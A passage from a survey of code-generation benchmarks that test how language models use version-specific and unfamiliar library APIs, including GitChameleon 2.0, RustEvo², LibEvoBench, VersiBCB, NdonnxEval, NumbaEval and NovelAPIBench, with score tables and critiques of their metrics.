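| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.36 | 66.17 | 78.20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.60 | 69.17 | 79.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.61 | 78.95 | 82.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.64 | 83.46 | 84.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.89 | 84.96 | 83.46 |

The two weaker models did clearly better without the example, because they often copied parts of it that did not suit the task. For the two 32-billion-parameter models, the difference was only one or two tasks. The claim that examples are the most useful part of documentation therefore holds mainly when an example closely matches the task.

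Even the larger Qwen model sometimes copied too much. One task required the call `ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, 2, 'SAME')`, but the example in the documentation used `'VALID'`, a different setting for the edges of the data. The model copied `'VALID'` and also passed the third argument by name, as `strides=2`, which the signature does not allow. A binding check would have caught the second mistake but not the first. When the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting, the model got both arguments right.

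## GitChameleon 2.0 and RustEvo²: calls that are valid only in some versions of a library

Whether an API exists depends on the version of the library. This program adds a row to a pandas table:

```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.DataFrame({"city": ["Oslo", "Cairo"], "population": [0.7, 10.2]})
rome = pd.DataFrame({"city": ["Rome"], "population": [2.8]})
result = df.append(rome)
```

With pandas 1.3.5, the version DS-1000 uses, `result` is a table of three cities. With pandas 2.0, the last line raises an error because the developers removed `append`. They had deprecated it in version 1.4, which means it still worked but produced a warning to stop using it. The recommended replacement, `pd.concat([df, rome])`, works in all three versions.

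The same output test would therefore accept this answer under pandas 1.3.5 and reject it under 2.0. Checks of the API call also depend on the library version, as with the boto3 signatures in CloudAPIBench.

Many projects stay on old versions because upgrading takes work. Cipollone and colleagues collected about 70,000 lists of required libraries from GitHub and found that projects often require versions well behind the latest one. A model trained on many years of code has probably seen both `append` and `concat`, and it has to choose the one that works in the user's version.

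### GitChameleon 2.0: a fixed environment for each task

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) tested this ability with 328 Python tasks in *GitChameleon 2.0*. They searched the change logs of popular libraries for changes that would break existing code. For each one, they wrote a task description, starter code, a reference solution and tests, which took about 350 hours in total. The tasks cover 26 libraries for scientific computing, data science and web development, in versions released from 2014 to 2023. The prompt states the required version, and the scorer runs the answer in an environment with that version installed.

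By design, most of these versions fall within the models' training data. GitChameleon 2.0 tests whether a model can distinguish between several library versions it has already seen, unlike TorchDataEval, which tests whether a model can use a library it has never seen.

Each task has a short visible test that a system may use while it works and a set of hidden tests that determine the score. The researchers wrote the visible tests by hand. They used Zencoder, a commercial coding agent, to write the hidden tests, and corrected the remaining errors partly by hand.

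Some of the tests check the call as well as the result. One task is to draw a violin plot, a chart of how values are distributed, using seaborn 0.13.0 with the bandwidth (the amount of smoothing) set to 1.5. GPT-4o-mini used `bw=1.5`, which that version still accepts with a warning, but the test rejected the answer with a message to use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead.

### Error messages, documentation and web search

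The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the model's answer passed all hidden tests. In the second column, the model had one attempt. In the third, it could also correct a failed answer after seeing the error from the visible test (self-debugging). In the fourth, it had one attempt with three retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Model | One attempt | Self-debugging | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
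| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8 | 67.7 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 63.4 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 64.9 | 52.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 65.9 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 61.3 | 56.7 |

With one attempt, the best models solved about half the tasks. The standard errors are just under 3 points, so the ranking of the four larger models is not very reliable. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

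Self-debugging helped most. In one task, the model had to calculate the exponential of every matrix in a batch using SciPy 1.8.1. GPT-4.5 called `linalg.expm` on the whole batch, which works only in newer versions. After seeing the error, it called the function on each matrix separately and passed.

These gains depend on having a test written by someone who already knows the right behaviour. The test's error message can also give away the answer. If the visible test for the violin plot prints the message above, the model can get the correct parameters directly from it. Some corrections also worked only for the visible test. GPT-4.1 passed the visible test in 49.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 76.8% after self-debugging, while its pass rate on the hidden tests rose only from 48.5% to 63.4%.

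Misra and colleagues also report an API hit rate, the share of answers that call every API in the reference solution. With self-debugging, GPT-4.1's score rose by 15 points, but its hit rate rose only from 46.8% to 48.3%, so most of the corrections can't have come from switching to the reference solution's APIs. The model may have fixed the arguments of an existing call or found another way to get the right result.

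Retrieval raised GPT-4.1's score by 10 points, but GPT-4.1-nano's by only 4. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result with retrieval, at 59.4%. The search returned only about half of the documents the tasks needed, even though it covered just 536 documents, each relevant to at least one task. Searching the full documentation of 26 libraries would be harder.

The researchers also tested agents, which can take several steps and use tools before answering. Each agent could search the web with one of three search tools, and some could also run code in an environment with the right libraries installed. The ranges cover the three search tools:

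| Model | Model alone | Agent with search | Agent with search and code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 40.0–44.1 | 51.4–55.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.1 | 44.1–46.5 | 44.4–49.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 23.9–33.5 | 33.2–50.0 |

Running code helped in eight of the nine comparisons. Search alone did little for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-4o did much worse as a searching agent than on its own. Poor search results may explain part of that drop, but the agent software may also have contributed, since GPT-4o improved slightly when it received documents in its prompt.

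Coding assistants, which also had internet access and could run commands, did little or no better than the same models alone. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 48.8%, the same as the model alone. GPT-4.1 scored 55.5% in the assistant Goose and 54.6% in the assistant Cline, 6 to 7 points higher than it scored alone. When the assistants were given only the starter code and the library version, without the task description, these three scores fell to between 19.2% and 38.4%.

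One failure shows how an assistant can have the right tools and still go wrong. Zencoder had to calculate a Bessel function, a standard function in physics, using PyTorch 1.10. It was supposed to use PyTorch's own version if one existed, and another library otherwise. It searched the web several times for `torch.special.i0`, found no clear answer and wrote the function itself. For large inputs it used the approximation

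I₀(x) ≈ eˣ / √(2πx)

At x = 20 this is about 0.6% too low, and the test allowed an error of only 0.001%. Looking up the name in an installed copy of PyTorch 1.10 would have answered the question faster than a web search.

### RustEvo²: the right API and the right result

Python libraries change slowly compared with Rust, a programming language whose developers release a new version about every six weeks. Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *RustEvo²*, collected 588 API changes, 380 from Rust's standard library and 208 from 15 other libraries. They distinguish four kinds:

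| Kind of change | What happens | Share of tasks | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | An experimental API becomes officially supported | 31.3% | 65.8% |
| Signature change | The parameters, return type or type rules change | 31.5% | 58.2% |
| Behavioural change | The signature stays the same, but the API works differently | 33.2% | 38.0% |
| Deprecation | The developers advise programmers to use something else | 4.1% | 40.4% |

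The averages are for ten models that had information about the API in their prompts. The figure for deprecations rests on only 24 tasks.

The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tasks, reference solutions and tests. The task descriptions don't name the required API, which makes them more realistic but also allows answers that do the job in an older way. For example, Rust 1.77.0 stabilised `first_chunk_mut`, which gives access to the first few elements of a sequence as a fixed-size array. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't told about the change, instead checked the length by hand and then converted a pointer in a way that turns off some of Rust's safety checks. That code works, so it would pass a test that checks only its output.

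For this reason, Liang and colleagues report API usage accuracy beside pass@1. This is the share of answers that use the required API correctly according to static analysis, which inspects code without running it. What the analysis looks for depends on the kind of change. For a deprecation, the answer must use the recommended replacement, and for a signature change, it must fit the new parameters or types. The researchers also report the share of individual test cases passed. These are the results for six of the models, in percent:

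| Model | API usage accuracy | Pass@1 | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2 | 65.3 | 83.6 |
| o1-mini | 70.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 68.4 | 55.4 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.6 | 55.3 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.7 | 48.1 | 80.3 |
| Grok 3 | 67.2 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

API usage accuracy is higher than pass@1 for every model, so many answers used the right API in a program that failed. For Grok 3, the two figures differ by 26.7 percentage points, so at least 26.7% of its answers did this. The share is higher if some answers passed without the required API, as the pointer conversion would have done.

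The last column suggests that many of these programs were nearly right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 80.3% of the test cases but solved only 48.1% of the tasks, since a single failed case fails the task. Behavioural changes probably also contribute to the gap. A call to an API whose behaviour has changed looks the same as before, so static analysis can easily find the call but may not detect that the rest of the program depends on the old behaviour.

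GitChameleon 2.0 seems to contradict these results. Behavioural changes were its easiest kind, with first-attempt scores of about 55% to 65%, and new features were its hardest, at 25% to 50%. But the two benchmarks test new features differently. In RustEvo², the model is told about the new API and has to use it, while in GitChameleon 2.0 it may have to use a library version that predates the feature. One such task is to compute the logarithm of a normal distribution's cumulative probability using PyTorch 1.9.0, which has no function for it, so the reference solution uses SciPy. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead called `log_cdf`, a PyTorch method that does not exist.

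Models also did worse on recent changes. Without information about the API, five models solved 56.1% of tasks on changes from 2023 and 32.5% of tasks on changes made after their training data ended. With that information, they solved 70.9% and 41.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of documentation for APIs they already know. But the two groups contain different tasks, and the later ones may be harder.

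On changes made after training, retrieval raised the average from 34.9% to 48.4%. The paper compares this with 57.7% for models that received the right information directly, but that average covers the whole benchmark, including older changes. The difference is therefore a poor estimate of how much better a perfect search would have been.

### LibEvoBench: tracing each API through 29 versions

GitChameleon 2.0 and RustEvo² each cover a few hundred selected changes. For LibEvoBench, Cipollone and colleagues traced the public APIs of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy through 29 versions in total. They installed each version and recorded its APIs and their signatures. They counted an API as present only if the official documentation also listed it. NovelAPIBench also compares releases, to select its tasks.

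The researchers call an API stable if its signature was the same in every version they covered, and evolving if it changed, appeared or disappeared. Evolving APIs made up between 33% and 71% of the total, depending on the library. These are average scores for the best model from each family, with a second OpenAI model for comparison:

| Model | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
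| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The averages measure both the choice of API and knowledge of its parameters. The researchers also rank the models by a single score. For each version, they take the harmonic mean of the stable score S and the evolving score E, 2SE/(S + E), which is closer to the lower score. They average this over the versions, then subtract half the standard deviation of E and half the share of answers that belong to another version. GPT-5.4 ranks first with 86.0, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 85.1, mainly because its results varied less between versions.

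When the models had to write signatures from memory for a given version, GPT-5.5 scored 99.0 on SciPy's stable APIs but 80.1 on the evolving ones. Of the parameters it listed for SciPy APIs whose signatures had changed, 4.5% belonged to another version and 16.2% appeared in no recorded signature. Parameters from another version were rarer, at about 2%, when the model only had to write a call, because a call usually needs only a few parameters.

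A description of the required API improved the choice of API by 10 to 20 points, but adding the library version hardly helped. A small effect is expected overall, because most of the APIs in the calling tasks are stable and the right answer is the same in every version. But the effect was also small for the evolving APIs alone, where stating the version changed GPT-5.5's score by 1.4 points for PyTorch, 0.9 for NumPy and −0.3 for SciPy.

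LibEvoBench compares API names instead of running the answers, so it counts an equally good alternative as a mistake. This probably makes all the scores somewhat too low, but it is unlikely to explain why evolving APIs are harder in all three libraries.

The models also worked without tools, whereas a modern agent might look up the documentation. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent does so only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and that an outdated call that still works gives it no reason to look. This argument is convincing for deprecated APIs but weaker for removed ones, because an agent that runs its code will see the error. Running code was what helped the agents in GitChameleon 2.0.

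### VersiBCB: strict and lenient scores

Whether a deprecated call should count as correct depends on the user. A programmer who will stay on pandas 1.5 can use `append`, but one who plans to upgrade to 2.0 should avoid it. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore score answers twice, once accepting deprecated calls and once rejecting them. Their benchmark, VersiBCB, adapts BigCodeBench tasks to 601 combinations of library versions. In generation tasks, the model writes a program from a description. In migration tasks, it adapts a program that works with one set of versions to work with another.

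For 82 tasks of each type, the researchers calculated a lenient score, which allows deprecated APIs, and a strict score, which accepts only current ones. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and three modified versions of it. The table shows two of these, one that uses retrieval and one with extra modules trained for particular library versions.

| System | Generation, strict | Generation, lenient | Migration, strict | Migration, lenient |
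|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.95 | 30.49 | 42.68 | 64.63 |
| With retrieval | 24.39 | 28.05 | 43.90 | 67.07 |
| With version modules | 26.83 | 31.71 | 50.00 | 80.49 |

In generation, the unmodified model solved 25 tasks by the lenient standard and 18 by the strict one, so seven of its working answers used a deprecated API. In migration, 18 working answers did, probably because the program to be migrated already contains the old call and the model leaves it in place as long as it works.

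Whether retrieval appears to help also depends on the standard, since it raised the strict generation score but lowered the lenient one. Each difference is only two tasks, so this could easily be chance, but the retrieved documentation could also have steered the model towards current APIs.

Larger models did better on the main set, which allows deprecated APIs and has about 335 tasks of each type. DeepSeek-V3 solved 23.9% of the generation tasks and 66.2% of the migration tasks. Wu and colleagues contrast the 23.9% with the model's 88.4% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. That comparison exaggerates the effect of library versions, because BigCodeBench tasks are much harder than HumanEval's. Scores on the same tasks with their original library versions would be a better baseline.

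### When the documentation contradicts the model's memory

If a library changes after a model's training, the documentation in the prompt may contradict what the model learned. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 270 real updates from eight Python libraries: 45 deprecations, 128 modified APIs and 97 new ones. Nearly half of the updates come from SciPy. The 11 models tested include GPT-4o mini and open models with up to 34 billion parameters. Their training data all ended before December 2023, and the updates came later. The models had to write a short example that used the updated API.

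The researchers scored the answers in two steps. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, first judged whether each answer had adopted the update at least in part. It agreed with human reviewers in 91.4% of 1,000 cases. The researchers then ran the answers that had adopted the update, using the exact library version that introduced the change.

| Information in the prompt | Adopted the update | Ran without an error, among those that adopted it |
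|---|---|---|
| Short description of the update | 74.64% | 42.55% |
| Description and full documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% |

The paper's abstract reports that an average of 42.55% of generated examples run, counting only answers that adopted the update. Multiplying this by the average adoption rate suggests that about 32% of all answers both adopted the update and ran, or about 62% with full documentation. Neither figure is a pass rate, because the researchers did not test the output. The second step, which checks whether the examples run, is similar to exec@1 but covers only some of the answers.

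The first step is necessary because code can run without using the updated API. In one case, GPT-4o mini received the documentation for `np.unique_values`, which NumPy 2.0.0 introduced, and instructions to reason step by step and check its work. It called the older `np.unique` instead and named a variable `unique_values`. The older function still exists, so the program runs and prints the right values, and only a check on the call itself shows that the model did not follow the documentation.

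Modified APIs were the hardest kind of update. Even with full documentation, only 58.19% of the answers that adopted such a change ran. A model that knows the API well may keep using its old parameters, which can't happen with a new API. The average across all three kinds of update rose from 66.36% to about 74% when the models were prompted to reason step by step and check their own answers.

Some of the remaining errors did not come from outdated knowledge. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to sort 781 answers that had adopted the update but still crashed. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of the crashes, but 47.9% were unrelated to the update and were mostly syntax errors and other ordinary programming mistakes. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, so they would probably score higher on this test even if they were no better at following new documentation.

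## NdonnxEval and NumbaEval: private-library tests rebuilt in 2026

By 2026, TorchData was too familiar to newer models to stand in for a private library. Zhang and colleagues therefore built two replacements, NdonnxEval and NumbaEval, on libraries released in June 2024. The new tasks need between four and seven APIs on average, while most TorchDataEval tasks need only one.

### Choosing the libraries and writing the tasks

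Zhang and colleagues chose ndonnx and numba-cuda after looking for libraries that the tested models would not know, that had changed substantially since their release, and that had active maintainers and detailed documentation.

ndonnx does array calculations much like NumPy's, but it can also export them to ONNX, a file format for machine learning models. numba-cuda lets Python programmers run calculations on an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU). This program uses it to double every number in an array called `data`:

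```python
from numba import cuda

@cuda.jit
def double(a):
    i = cuda.grid(1)
    if i < a.size:
        a[i] *= 2

d = cuda.to_device(data)
double[4, 128](d)
result = d.copy_to_host()
```

This small program needs four APIs. `double` is a kernel, a function that many GPU threads run at the same time. `grid` gives each thread its number, so each works on a different element. `to_device` copies the data to the GPU, and the next line starts 4 blocks of 128 threads. A kernel can't return a value, so the program fetches the result with `copy_to_host`.

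Five programmers with an average of more than four years' experience wrote the tasks. They used GPT-5.2 to help consult the documentation and to draft tests, which they then revised. Reviewers agreed with each other 87% to 92% of the time. Every task has a reference solution that passes its tests. The whole effort took more than 150 hours.

| | NdonnxEval | NumbaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 169 | 187 |
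| Required APIs per task, on average | 4.56 | 6.73 |
| Tests per task, on average | 9.00 | 9.10 |
| APIs in the library | 179 | 725 |

### The right documentation was not enough

Most earlier work on private libraries tried to improve retrieval, on the assumption that a model could use an API once it had the documentation. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in an oracle setting, with the signature and a description of every required API in the prompt. These are the pass@1 scores in percent:

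| Model | NdonnxEval, no documentation | NdonnxEval, the right APIs | NumbaEval, no documentation | NumbaEval, the right APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.36 | 38.05 | 10.59 | 17.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.37 | 52.60 | 16.04 | 24.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.86 | 30.36 | 8.13 | 13.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.99 | 48.60 | 35.88 | 44.20 |

Documentation helped every model, but only one solved more than half of either set. DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger than any model in the table, rose only from 29.95% to 39.04% on NumbaEval, equivalent to 17 more tasks.

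On NumbaEval, the larger Llama model scored far higher without documentation than the smaller one did with it. With five attempts per task, documentation raised the larger model's score only from 59.28% to 62.08%, so the model apparently needed documentation for few of the tasks it could solve.

Zhang and colleagues show two typical failures by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on NdonnxEval. In one, the model left out the conversion mentioned in the introduction, writing `ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)` instead of `ndonnx.multiply(ndonnx.asarray(x), gain)`.

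In the other task, the model had to divide one array by another and put a fallback value wherever the divisor was zero. The prompt gave the signature `where(cond, a, b)`, which picks values from `a` where the condition is true and from `b` elsewhere. With shorter variable names, the central lines of the answer were:

```python
q = ndonnx.divide(x, y)
is_zero = ndonnx.where(y == 0)
q = ndonnx.where(is_zero, fallback, q)
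```

The second line crashes because `a` and `b` are missing. The third line uses the same API with the right number of arguments, so a missed signature does not fully explain the error. The model may have reproduced a NumPy usage, since NumPy's `where` also accepts a condition alone and then returns the positions where it is true. The program needs only one `where` call, `ndonnx.where(y == 0, fallback, q)`.

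### Four measures of library use

Pass@k counts both of these answers as failures and gives no reason. Exec@k adds only that they crashed. Zhang and colleagues therefore report four more measures:

- The library invocation rate is the share of answers that call the library at all.
- Required API recall is the share of a task's required APIs that the answer calls.
- The non-existent-call rate is the share of calls to the library that name an API it does not have.
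- The signature-error rate shows how often calls break the API's signature, for example by leaving out a required argument.

The answer with `multiply` calls the library, names a real API and fits its signature, so it passes three of the measures. Only recall indicates a problem, at 50%, because the answer uses one of the two required APIs. The faulty `where` call, by contrast, is a signature error.

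The table shows the averages in percent for the three smaller models:

| Measure | NdonnxEval, no documentation | NdonnxEval, the right APIs | NumbaEval, no documentation | NumbaEval, the right APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library invocation rate | 95.50 | 93.83 | 91.80 | 92.58 |
| Required API recall | 21.12 | 46.87 | 26.05 | 52.56 |
| Non-existent-call rate | 26.27 | 1.58 | 8.28 | 2.38 |
| Signature-error rate | 5.11 | 2.56 | 1.04 | 2.60 |

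Without documentation, the models nearly always tried to use ndonnx, but they called only about a fifth of the required APIs, and about a quarter of their calls were to APIs that don't exist. With documentation, such calls almost disappeared. The models still called fewer than half of the required APIs on NdonnxEval, even though the prompt listed all of them.

Signature errors became more common on NumbaEval when the models had documentation. Recall also doubled, so the errors probably increased because the models were calling more APIs they didn't know and getting some of those calls wrong, not because the documentation confused them.

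Per-call error rates can understate a problem, since one bad call is enough to crash a program. If an answer made five library calls and errors were independent, only about 15% of answers would be free of invented names and signature errors at the rates for NdonnxEval without documentation. The share of answers that ran was higher, at 26%, perhaps because errors cluster in certain answers. Invalid calls could therefore account for most of the crashes.

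With documentation, the same calculation gives 81%, but only 53% of the answers ran. Many of the remaining crashes must have had other causes, such as passing the wrong kind of array to `multiply`. This is good evidence for Zhang and colleagues' main claim that knowing which APIs exist and their signatures doesn't ensure that a model can use them.

### Correct answers with low recall, and wrong answers with full recall

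Required API recall depends on the reference solution, so it can penalise a correct answer that uses different API calls. For instance, a program could scale an array with `ndonnx.asarray(x) * gain`. The `*` operator does the same job as `multiply`, but the answer would presumably get only 50% for recall because it never calls `multiply` by name.

The published averages suggest that passing answers fairly often leave out an API that the benchmark counts as required. With documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder passed NdonnxEval's tests in 52.60% of cases, but its recall was 47.38%. If every passing answer had called all the required APIs, recall averaged over the answers would have been at least 52.60%, so some passing answers must have left one out.

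Recall also doesn't measure whether the program is correct. *Learning from Execution* describes a task that requires scaling each row of a table to a given mean. The model called all four APIs listed in its prompt but used each row's sum instead of its mean. For the row 1, 2, 3 and a target mean of 4, the right factor is 4/2, which gives 2, 4, 6. Dividing by the sum gives a factor of 4/6 and a mean of only 1.33. The program ran without an error and would have had perfect recall, so only a test of the output could catch the mistake.

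The library invocation rate gives some limited information about answers that bypass the library. On NdonnxEval without documentation, 4.5% of answers never called ndonnx, while 19.9% passed on average. Even if every answer without a call had passed, most passing answers would still have used the library.

The same reasoning supports a much weaker conclusion about NumbaEval, where 8.2% of answers never called the library and only 11.6% passed. In principle, most of the passing answers could have bypassed the library. Settling this would require the share of answers that both passed and called the library, which can't be calculated from the separate averages. An answer can also call the library but ignore the result, or call it for a trivial step and do the main work in plain Python.

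### Retrieval, source code and examples

Zhang and colleagues also tried three retrieval methods, which found only 19% to 23% of the required APIs on NdonnxEval and 4% to 10% on NumbaEval. Retrieval may be so hard on NumbaEval because the task descriptions have little wording in common with the API documentation. The GPU program above, for example, uses `to_device` and `grid`, but a request to double some numbers doesn't mention copying data to the GPU or numbering threads.

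With so much irrelevant documentation, retrieval sometimes made the results worse. The simplest method lowered DeepSeek-Coder's score on NdonnxEval from 20.36% to 14.97% but raised Qwen2.5-Coder's from 23.37% to 28.40%.

The harm was greater on tasks that didn't need the library. With retrieved numba-cuda documentation in its prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 85.43% to 58.96% on HumanEval, whose problems need only ordinary Python. Asked to check whether all the keys of a dictionary were in the same letter case, Llama 3.1 8B copied the dictionary to the GPU, launched a kernel and failed every test. NdonnxEval and NumbaEval can't measure this tendency because all of their tasks call for the library, whereas a company's assistant would also have to recognise when not to use it.

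More detailed information about the right APIs did not reliably help either. When Zhang and colleagues added the APIs' source code to the oracle prompt for two models, scores hardly changed on NdonnxEval but fell on NumbaEval, from 24.97% to 5.08% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 13.10% to 5.13% for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts may have become too long and distracting for models of this size.

Usage examples worked better than documentation on NumbaEval. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 30.96% with four retrieved examples, six points more than with the right documentation. On NdonnxEval, documentation worked better, with a score of 52.60% compared with 41.89% for examples. The NumbaEval result makes some sense, since a GPU program needs several calls in a fixed pattern, which an example shows and a list of signatures doesn't. But the examples came from a large set of tasks that the researchers had generated for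 training, and a company with a new private library may have few examples to search.

### PriCoder: training on generated tasks

Zhang and colleagues built the two benchmarks to evaluate PriCoder, a method that trains a model on tasks it generates itself. The model first writes simple tasks and solutions from the documentation of a few APIs, then combines them into longer ones. A filter discards solutions that are not valid Python or that fail tests the model wrote, and the model also judges whether each remaining task is realistic and correctly solved. The researchers trained each model further on 20,000 examples for ndonnx or 6,000 for numba-cuda. On NdonnxEval, without documentation in the prompt, average recall rose from 21.12% to 62.15%, the non-existent-call rate fell from 26.27% to 4.32%, and the signature-error rate fell from 5.11% to 1.80%. Average pass@1 rose from 19.9% to 42.8%,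 slightly above the 40.3% that the original models reached with the right documentation. On NumbaEval, average pass@1 rose from 11.6% to 27.8%.

Most of this gain came from programs that no longer crashed. On NumbaEval, the share of answers that ran rose from 24% to 58%, but about half of those that ran were wrong, both before and after training. On NdonnxEval, about 77% of the answers that ran passed, both before and after training. The comparison is rough because the programs that began to run after training may belong to harder tasks, but it suggests that PriCoder mainly helped the models write API calls that work and improved the surrounding program logic less.

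A control experiment suggests that the models learned the libraries and not just the task format. After training on numba-cuda examples, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 23.55% on NdonnxEval, almost the same as before. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse after the same training. The two benchmarks therefore measure knowledge of a particular library, as PandasEval and NumpyEval did.

Similar tasks in the training data don't seem to explain the result either. At most 1.15% of the generated examples used exactly the same set of APIs as any benchmark task. When Zhang and colleagues removed the examples most similar to NdonnxEval tasks and retrained two models, the scores were almost the same as when they removed an equal number at random.

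Training Qwen2.5-Coder on the library's source code, which a company would already have, lowered the model's score from 23.37% to 19.76% on NdonnxEval and from 16.04% to 2.41% on NumbaEval. The source code shows how each API is implemented, but the model is tested on writing programs that call it.

### How unfamiliar the two libraries really are

Besides using release dates, Zhang and colleagues tested the models' memory by giving each of the three smaller models the name of an API and asking for its signature. On the first attempt, the best model exactly reproduced 0.22% of ndonnx signatures and 7.32% of numba-cuda signatures. Some numba-cuda signatures have only one basic parameter, so a model could guess them.

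This shows that the models had not memorised the signatures, but a programmer can call a function correctly without knowing its full signature. The models were evidently good at guessing, since without documentation the signature-error rate for ndonnx was only 5.11% and about three quarters of the calls were to APIs that exist.

According to ndonnx's *Getting Started* guide, the library "will feel familiar" to NumPy users because it includes everything in the Array API standard, a shared specification for array libraries. Code written to the standard runs unchanged on NumPy, JAX and ndonnx, according to QuantCo's *ndonnx* page on GitHub. A model that has learned the standard has therefore already learned much of ndonnx, including `multiply`, `divide` and the three-argument form of `where`. It would have far fewer such clues to a company's own library for, say, processing insurance claims.

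ndonnx does have features of its own. A program can create an array that has a shape and a data type but no values, in order to record a calculation for export. The failures that the two papers show involve ordinary arithmetic instead, so it is unclear how much NdonnxEval tests what is new about the library.

The case for treating numba-cuda as an unknown library is weaker still. The package is new, but it took over GPU support that had been part of Numba for years, and programs still import it as `numba.cuda`. *Evaluation of OpenAI Codex for HPC Parallel Programming Models Kernel Generation* (2023) tested a coding model on Numba a year before numba-cuda came out. The results for Numba were worse than for two other Python GPU programming tools, which the researchers thought might be more popular. Older models may have known Numba poorly, but it was hardly absent from their training data.

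*Learning from Execution* repeated the oracle experiment with two larger models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-Plus. These are the pass@1 scores in percent:

| Model | NdonnxEval, no documentation | NdonnxEval, the right APIs | NumbaEval, no documentation | NumbaEval, the right APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 12.19 | 44.79 | 26.10 | 27.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.26 | 51.48 | 52.94 | 53.48 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 34.91 | 56.21 | 52.41 | 56.68 |

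With the right documentation, Qwen3-32B solved one more task on NumbaEval and GLM-4-Plus solved eight more. The researchers found that many of the task descriptions and starter code contain strong hints about GPU programming. A model with general knowledge of CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, can solve some of the tasks from those hints. For larger models, NumbaEval therefore seems to test mostly GPU programming. The gains of 21 to 33 points on NdonnxEval are better evidence that the documentation contained information the models needed.

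The first row of the table also shows why scores from different papers are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues tested the same Qwen2.5-Coder model on the same tasks without documentation, but their score was 11 points higher on NdonnxEval and 10 points lower on NumbaEval. These differences are larger than most of the gains from documentation on NumbaEval. They used a temperature of 0.5, while this experiment used 0, and the prompts may have differed too.

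Neither paper tests the leading models of 2026, and scores for those models don't seem to be available on either benchmark. One reason, according to *Learning from Execution*, is that the newest models may already have seen the libraries or related data. They would probably do much better, but a high score would be hard to interpret because both libraries have been public since 2024 and the benchmarks are now public too. Rerunning the signature test on each new model would at least give some idea of what it had memorised.

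### MemCoder: learning from earlier attempts

*Learning from Execution* used the two benchmarks to test MemCoder, which improves a model's use of a library without retraining the model. MemCoder keeps notes on individual APIs, on pairs of APIs that pass data to each other, and on whole tasks. It runs the tests on each answer and saves the code if it passes. If the answer fails, a language model looks for the cause and writes a short guideline for next time. Later prompts include the relevant notes alongside the retrieved documentation.

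One of these notes covers the same mistake as the `multiply` example. A model with retrieved documentation wrote code that called `greater_equal` on raw data and crashed. With MemCoder, the prompt also included a note, taken from an earlier failure, to convert the data with `asarray` first, and the new answer passed.

MemCoder raised pass@1 by 18.41 points on average over retrieval alone. GLM-4-Plus improved from 33.14% to 69.23% on NdonnxEval with one retrieval method, and Llama 3.1 8B from 6.31% to 45.99% on NumbaEval with another. The researchers checked 150 of the model's judgements and guidelines by hand and found 80.8% of them accurate.

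These scores measure something different from the oracle scores, because MemCoder learns from the benchmark's own tests as it works through the tasks. That setup is reasonable for a company that has tests for its code and wants an assistant to improve over time. The scores are a weaker measure of how well a model can use a library on first reading the documentation, and they may depend on the order of the tasks.

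The gain on NumbaEval may also depend on how similar the tasks are. Without the notes on whole tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 45.99% to 15.88%, while GLM-4-Plus's fell only from 71.12% to 68.45%. MemCoder retrieves these notes only when an earlier task's description closely matches the new one, so the smaller model probably solved many tasks by adapting code from similar ones. If so, the 187 tasks are not fully independent, which makes NumbaEval scores less precise.

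## NovelAPIBench: recording calls to the required API while the program runs

In NovelAPIBench, an answer that never invokes the required API fails even if its output is right, whereas NdonnxEval and NumbaEval pass any answer with the right output and use required API recall only as a side measure. To test models on unfamiliar code, Liu and colleagues collect recent additions and changes from 21 public Python libraries and keep only the tasks that the tested model fails, rather than choosing one or two libraries that models probably don't know.

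### From two releases to a set of tasks

A program first compares two releases of each library, the last one up to December 2023 and a newer one. It installs both, lists their public functions, classes and methods, and selects the non-deprecated ones that are new or have a different signature.

This comparison doesn't detect APIs that keep their signature but change their behaviour. Such changes had the lowest pass rate in RustEvo², so NovelAPIBench probably misses some of the hardest updates.

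For each selected API, the pipeline collects four kinds of information:

- the signature, with the API's full import path and notes on its parameters
- usage examples, which a language model writes from the documentation
- a description of how the API works, in ordinary language
- the source code, without the explanatory text that programmers write inside it

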